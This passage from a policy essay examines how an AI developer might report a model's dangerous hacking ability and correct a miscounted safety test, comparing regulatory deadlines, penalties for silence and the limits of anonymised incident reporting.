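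Both 2024 papers propose some protection for companies that take part. Kolt and colleagues suggest a safe harbour, a rule that companies do not become legally liable by taking part. O'Brien and colleagues suggest a type of contract already common at the Department of Homeland Security. Under it, the company would promise accurate and complete information, and the agencies would promise to use it only for agreed purposes, keep it from competitors and report any breach of security.

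A single rule for the whole file would work badly. Agencies should use the exploits only for defence, because a developer that expects the government to stockpile them has good reason to withhold them. Officials need to be free to act on the model's ability, since a promise never to restrict the model would leave them unable to stop a dangerous release. They could still promise not to fine the company for making the discovery. The company deserves protection over the false figure only if the error was honest and it corrects the figure promptly.

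The company's main reason for silence is fear of delay, which this bargain would not remove. The company may therefore value a promise about how quickly officials will decide more than a promise not to impose fines.

### How long officials have to answer

| Rule | Waiting period | If officials have not answered by then |
|---|---|---|
| US merger filing | 30 days, and a further 30 after the companies answer a second request | The companies may complete the deal |
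| First human trial of a drug | 30 days | The trial may begin |
| Approval of a new drug | Usually about ten months | The company still can't sell the drug |
| US export licence | Up to 90 days | The exporter still can't ship |
| EU Model Report | None | The developer may release the model |
| US early access to AI models | Up to 30 days, voluntary | No law stops the developer from going ahead |

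The American AI period is less useful than its length suggests because, under the White House order, it ends when trusted partners get the model rather than at public release. If the company planned to give partners access on day 28, a full 30-day period would have had to start two days before anyone discovered the danger. An earlier outline had a 90-day period, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). That period would have had to start about two months before the discovery, around the time of the faulty test.

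The order also sets no deadline for the government's replies, which WSGR Data Advisor (2026) says could make it hard for developers to plan. The company might ask on day 3 whether its model is covered and still have no answer on day 42.

A drug-style review would create the opposite problem. If officials accepted the file on day 10 and took ten months, they would decide on about day 310. If the developer had a new model ready every four months, its next two would be ready on about days 162 and 282, so officials would be ruling on a model the company no longer wanted to sell. The company might also abandon the application and file for the newest model, which would waste most of the review. Meanwhile, its staff could have used the first model to help build the other two.

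Officials could avoid some of this by tying their decision to the ability and the safeguards instead of the model's name. They might rule, for example, that the developer may not put any model with at least this level of hacking skill on general release until maintainers have fixed the 30 flaws and a filter has passed a stated test. The ruling would apply to the next two models without a fresh review of the same danger. Officials would still have to check each new model for dangers the first one lacked.

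If officials had 30 days from receiving a complete file, they would have to answer by day 40, two days before the planned release. They could extend the deadline once, by another 30 days, if they gave written reasons. They would also need to reply within a day or two about internal use, because it already poses a risk. If they missed the final deadline, the company could release the model, as in merger review, where companies can proceed once the deadline passes. Congress would have to pass a statute that allows the extension and sets a legal standard for stopping a release.

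### Correcting the earlier test

The company has to correct the 10 per cent figure wherever it sent it. California's provision for amending incident reports doesn't mention internal-use summaries. The draft Great American AI Act has a seven-day limit that applies when an auditor learns that an earlier finding no longer holds, and this would be a good rule to borrow. The correction would then be due on day 7, before the full file.

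Besides correcting the number, the company should keep the original report, explain the miscounting and list every decision that relied on the wrong number, beginning with the approval of internal use. It should also check every other test that used the same software. If that software crashed during tests of whether the model could help make a biological weapon, the company might have a second false result that nobody has noticed. The FDA asks for a similar search when it doubts a drug company's data.

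The company's treatment would depend on whose rules applied. A drug regulator might stop reviewing the application until the search was complete, and antitrust officials might question the executive who certified the filing. Export officials would reduce the penalty if they had not already learned of the error. A shielded body would simply accept the correction. If the report had been published, the company would have to correct the public record, and outside researchers might have spotted the crashes earlier.

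Kolt and colleagues would punish negligent or deliberate misreporting, which would spare honest mistakes. The records should help show which kind of error occurred. If testers had told managers about the crashes before the company sent the figure to California, it would be hard to call the mistake honest.

Officials also make mistakes, so the company needs a way to challenge their decisions. WSGR Data Advisor notes that a developer can do little to contest a government decision that its model is covered, because the evidence is classified and the order doesn't define the standard. The Federation of American Scientists wants outside research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, to check the government's tests. One of these centres, which do not depend on money from AI developers, could rerun the 16 valid attempts and the 24 that crashed, and give both sides the result.

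### What silence would cost

The company could instead say nothing, quietly correct its records and release the model on day 42. If the deadline to report was day 3, it would be 39 days late. It would owe at most about $2.1 million at the merger rate of $53,088 a day, or up to $39 million at the $1 million a day in the draft Great American AI Act. A drug-style regulator could refuse to approve the model, which would probably cost the company much more. An exporter that kept quiet would lose its discount, while a company in a purely voluntary scheme would owe nothing. If the rules relied on publication, a watchdog might notice a missing test report, but only if the company had promised to publish one.

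Kolt and colleagues propose that developers in voluntary schemes pay a deposit in advance and recover it in stages as long as they take part in good faith. This would give developers a financial reason to keep a voluntary promise, but someone would still have to discover that a developer had withheld information. The reciprocity rule has a similar weakness, because a company could submit minor findings, keep this one secret and continue to receive its competitors' reports.

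A failure to report is easier to detect in this case than in many others. With 500 engineers using the model, one of them may well notice what it can do and wonder why the company has not reported it. The company could hide the capability much more easily if only five testers knew about it. Legal protections therefore need to cover employees who simply use a model as well as safety staff. The law would also need to require testing, since Kolt and colleagues warn that a duty to disclose results may discourage some developers from testing thoroughly.

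### When six developers make anonymity impossible

Under the merger model, the public might never see a summary of the file. A drug-style regulator would publish one when it approved the AI model, and export officials would normally publish nothing about an individual case. A shielded body would publish the lesson without the company's name. Supporters of publication would want a summary that names the company as soon as it was safe. California has chosen anonymised statistics for its annual reports on incidents, but these protect companies' anonymity poorly because the industry is so small.

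The Center for American Progress lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as the clear American leaders and Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft as other frontier model developers. Suppose an annual report on these six companies discloses that one of them, without naming it, found a dangerous hacking ability in the third quarter. A reader with no other information has a one in six chance of guessing which. If the reader knows that only three companies were preparing a release that quarter, the chance rises to one in three. If just one of those three then postponed its release without explanation, most readers would suspect it.

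Each competitor knows that it did not file the report, so it has only five candidates to consider, while an outsider has six. The five companies that did not file also have a reason to tell customers so, and once all five have done that, everyone can identify the company that filed.

Separate reports can reveal the developer's name by subtraction. Suppose a federal office counts three such findings among six developers, and California, using the same definition and dates, counts two among the five of them it covers. The sixth developer must have reported the remaining one. A single report can also identify every developer if it says that all six reported at least one incident.

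Statistical offices often handle this problem by withholding any figure that comes from fewer than a set number of companies. If the minimum were three, the report would omit the invented case and almost everything else that happened to only one or two developers. Officials could reach the minimum by combining several years and many types of incident, but readers would then learn little about any particular danger.

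Giving up anonymity and controlling the timing would be more honest. On the day of release, officials could publish a short summary that named the developer, described the ability in general terms, gave the corrected 25 per cent figure and listed the conditions they had set. If the company cancelled the release, officials could publish the summary once the flaws were repaired. Details of each flaw would stay secret until the software's maintainer had fixed it. The company could publish hashes of those details with the summary, so outsiders could later confirm what it had known at the time.
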